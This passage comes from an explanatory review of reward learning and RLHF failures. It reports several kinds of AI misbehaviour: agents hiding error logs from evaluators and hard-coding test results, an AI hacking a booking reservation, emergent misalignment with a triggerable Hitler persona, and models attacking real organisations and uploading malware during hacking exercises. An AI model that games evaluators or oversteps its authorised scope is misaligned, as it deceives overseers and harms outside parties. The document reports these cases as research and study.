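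| Points for usefulness | Points per emoji | Chance of preferring the useful answer | Score of a useful answer with no emojis | Score of a useless answer with ten emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 20 |

More comparisons of the same kind would not help. If the reward model matches the second or third row, the language model learns to write useless answers full of emojis. An agent that treated all three rows as possible would have a reason to ask someone to compare the two answers on the right of the table. Dragan thinks that committing to a single estimate of the reward is a large part of the problem, and that systems should keep a full distribution instead.

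She also restates the lava example for reward models. Suppose a reward model learns that people like to feel happy. Years later, new science makes it possible to give people a falsely rosy picture of the world. Nothing like this came up in training, so the reward model never learned to penalise it. Dragan admits this sounds like science fiction. A more ordinary gap concerns the amount of persuasion. A little may help a model teach someone, so people approve of it in training. But they never see a large amount, so the reward model doesn't learn that they would object to it.

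In 2015, Dragan worried that a robot told to clean a room would not be able to tell that people cared about a house of cards in it. Today's language models can easily tell this. Her concern now is that developers train them to earn a high score from a reward model built from human feedback, rather than to act on the information they already have about people's wishes. In terms of the path example, a language model may start with an excellent prior about lava, but RLHF has no step that puts this prior into the reward.

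Developers could ask the language model what people want. Dragan finds this promising but not yet reliable. She describes a model that was asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real improvements were too costly. The model refused when asked for an explanation, but agreed when asked for only a yes or no.

### When evaluators see only part of the work

A full distribution over rewards helps with gaps in the feedback, but Dragan warns that it does not help when the feedback is systematically biased. In her example, a user asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on another customer's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, which they would not have done if they had known about the hack.

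Lang and colleagues analyse this kind of error in a simple case. An AI agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees a log of the results but not the commands. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation of CUDA does not appear in the log.

Suppose hiding an error costs the evaluator one point on top of the failure itself. The evaluator sees a log that mentions only the drivers, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has hidden a failure and a 90% chance that it stopped after the drivers. With the paper's other values, the possible outcomes are:

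| What the agent did | True value | What the log shows | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed both | 11 | Two successes | 11 |
| Failed to install CUDA and showed the error | −4 | One success and an error | −4 |
| Failed to install CUDA and hid the error | −5 | One success | 0.4 |
| Stopped after the drivers | 1 | One success | 0.4 |

If half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed, an agent that shows its errors earns an average of 3.5 points, and one that hides them earns 3. But to the evaluator, the agent that hides errors appears to earn 5.7, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide them. With these numbers, RLHF stops favoring hiding errors only when the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

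Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, the agent installs a package, and a successful installation normally produces no message. An evaluator who doubts that a silent agent has done the work will give it too little credit. The agent then learns to produce a long log to prove its success, even though the evaluator would rather not read it.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that RLHF must produce at least one of the two if the evaluator sees a fixed view of each situation and the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator is not actually the best.

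Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything the agent did, so it treats approval of a clean log as approval of the hidden error. Rob made the same kind of mistake when he wrongly believed that Alice's map had a path C.

Lang and colleagues tried to correct this by building the evaluator's beliefs into the inference. They used a simulated evaluator, so they knew its beliefs exactly. Standard RLHF learned the wrong behaviour in all four test cases, while the corrected version learned the right behaviour in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case did not determine the reward.

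The remaining failure shows why knowing the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the evaluator's feedback can reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, an average of 11 points could mean that both are worth 11, or that an ordinary success is worth 1 and a success with errors suppressed is worth 21. An agent that settles on the second possibility will suppress errors. This is the same problem as Rob's tie between r1 and r2, except that here the agent did both things in training and the evaluator could not tell them apart.

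Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback does determine the reward, a small enough error in the beliefs attributed to the evaluator causes only a small error in the inferred reward. This result is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's theorems about discounting and dynamics, but it covers only mistakes about beliefs. Lang and colleagues still assume that the evaluator chooses by the exponential rule.

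### Modelling what evaluators believe

People do not form beliefs about every file on a computer, so in practice nobody could write down an evaluator's beliefs in the detail that this correction needs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling only the features that people care about. They use two sums:

true value = Σ (strength of each feature) × (its reward)

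value to the evaluator = Σ (strength the evaluator believes it has) × (its reward)

An early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball illustrates the idea. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. If holding the ball is worth 5 points and hovering in front of it is worth nothing, an evaluator who makes this mistake gives the clip 5 points, and standard RLHF assigns those points to hovering. An agent that knew what the evaluator believed would assign them to holding the ball, and could learn from the clip that it should grasp the ball even if it had never done so.

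Human feedback changes what counts as a designed situation, because evaluators judge the situation they have in mind, which may not be the one that occurred. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the value of everything the agent could do if the evaluator's beliefs, across all observations, cover the combinations of features possible in the environment. If the hand sometimes crushed the ball in training but no evaluator noticed, we could learn no more about crushing from their feedback than we could learn about lava from a map without it.

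The agent still needs to know which features people have in mind, and nobody has a list of them, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. The agent can use a richer model of beliefs, as long as that model can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback that the correct model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, translated into human concepts. The richer model must also add no ambiguity of its own, which becomes harder as it gains features that the feedback has to determine. They have not tested this theoretical proposal in experiments.

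### Telling a model about its training situation

Both of these proposals correct the inference after people have given their feedback. Another approach, which two groups developed independently in 2025 and call inoculation prompting, changes the description of the situation while the language model is learning. It tests whether information about the training situation changes what a model carries over to other situations. This idea is related to inverse reward design but differs from it, because the model does not infer a distribution over human rewards.

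Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to a set of maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained the existing model further) on this small set of examples. When the examples included no special instruction, the model went on to use both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out of the test, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model rarely used capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

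The researchers got a similar result with a mixture of languages. After training on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added the instruction only to the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

The more important tests concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. In the insecure-code setting, an instruction that described the hidden errors also worked, but a similarly worded one that did not mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues think a suitable instruction makes the bad examples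 less surprising, so training on them changes the model's general behaviour less.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, came closer to describing a designed situation. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming answers that passed one visible test by hard-coding the result. In one instruction, they told the model that this environment judged it only on whether its code passed that test. They tried four instructions during training that described or demonstrated the cheating. All four worked better than adding a request for good behaviour only at test time. With two of them, the model performed better than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Four unrelated instructions, such as one about programming style, did much worse.

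The technique also worked in three other settings, which involved a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, excessive agreement with users, and toxic replies on Reddit. In general, the more an instruction made the model misbehave before training, the better it prevented the behaviour after training. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, the model did not respond to the instructions before training, so the researchers could not use this rule to choose between instructions.

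Small changes in wording sometimes had a large effect. In the experiment on agreement, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Developers also have to know about the bad behaviour beforehand to describe it, which is the same difficulty Alice had with lava.

The instruction explains why the training answers contain cheating, much as the training map explains why Alice's proxy has no penalty for lava. But while Rob explicitly works out where Alice's proxy applies, the language model has to learn the corresponding boundary from examples and may get it wrong.

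*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. An earlier study had found no general misalignment in models trained this way, and these models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the same questions appeared in a message about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

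In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking personal answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the formatting of the training examples. The researchers then inoculated new models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when the test included no instruction. When the test included the training instruction, those nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Many also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, which shows that they had learned to respond to the wording of the instruction more than to its meaning.

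Training a model on its own answers reduces the problem. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned from deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then answered general questions under the training instruction. Its responses were misaligned 21.6% of the time when the wrong answers came from another model and 11.6% of the time when they were its own. When it had learned from its own answers, instructions similar or opposite to the training instruction no longer triggered any misalignment. This matters because Anthropic, which develops Claude, has used inoculation prompting in training that probably resembles this second case. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes adapters, small sets of added weights, as an improvement on prompts and reports fewer surprising triggers.

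### Mistaking the real world for an exercise

An agent that treats designed situations differently has to detect when it is in one. A recent series of accidents illustrates the risk of getting this wrong, although the connection with inverse reward design is an interpretation that the investigators did not make.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

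A wrong label was only part of the cause. In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The September assessment withdraws this explanation and attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness instead. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When the investigators reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged the possibility of harm more often, but its behaviour did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous.

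Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach it from the exercise network and the name matched the fictional target's. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. So an agent can know that a target is real and still be wrong about whether people meant its instructions to apply to that target.

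Even an honest belief that a situation is probably simulated does not justify acting as if it certainly is. Suppose an attack gains 1 point in an exercise but loses 100 points in the real world. A model that is 95% sure it is in an exercise should expect to lose about 4 points by attacking. Attacking is worthwhile only if the target has less than about a 1% chance of being real.
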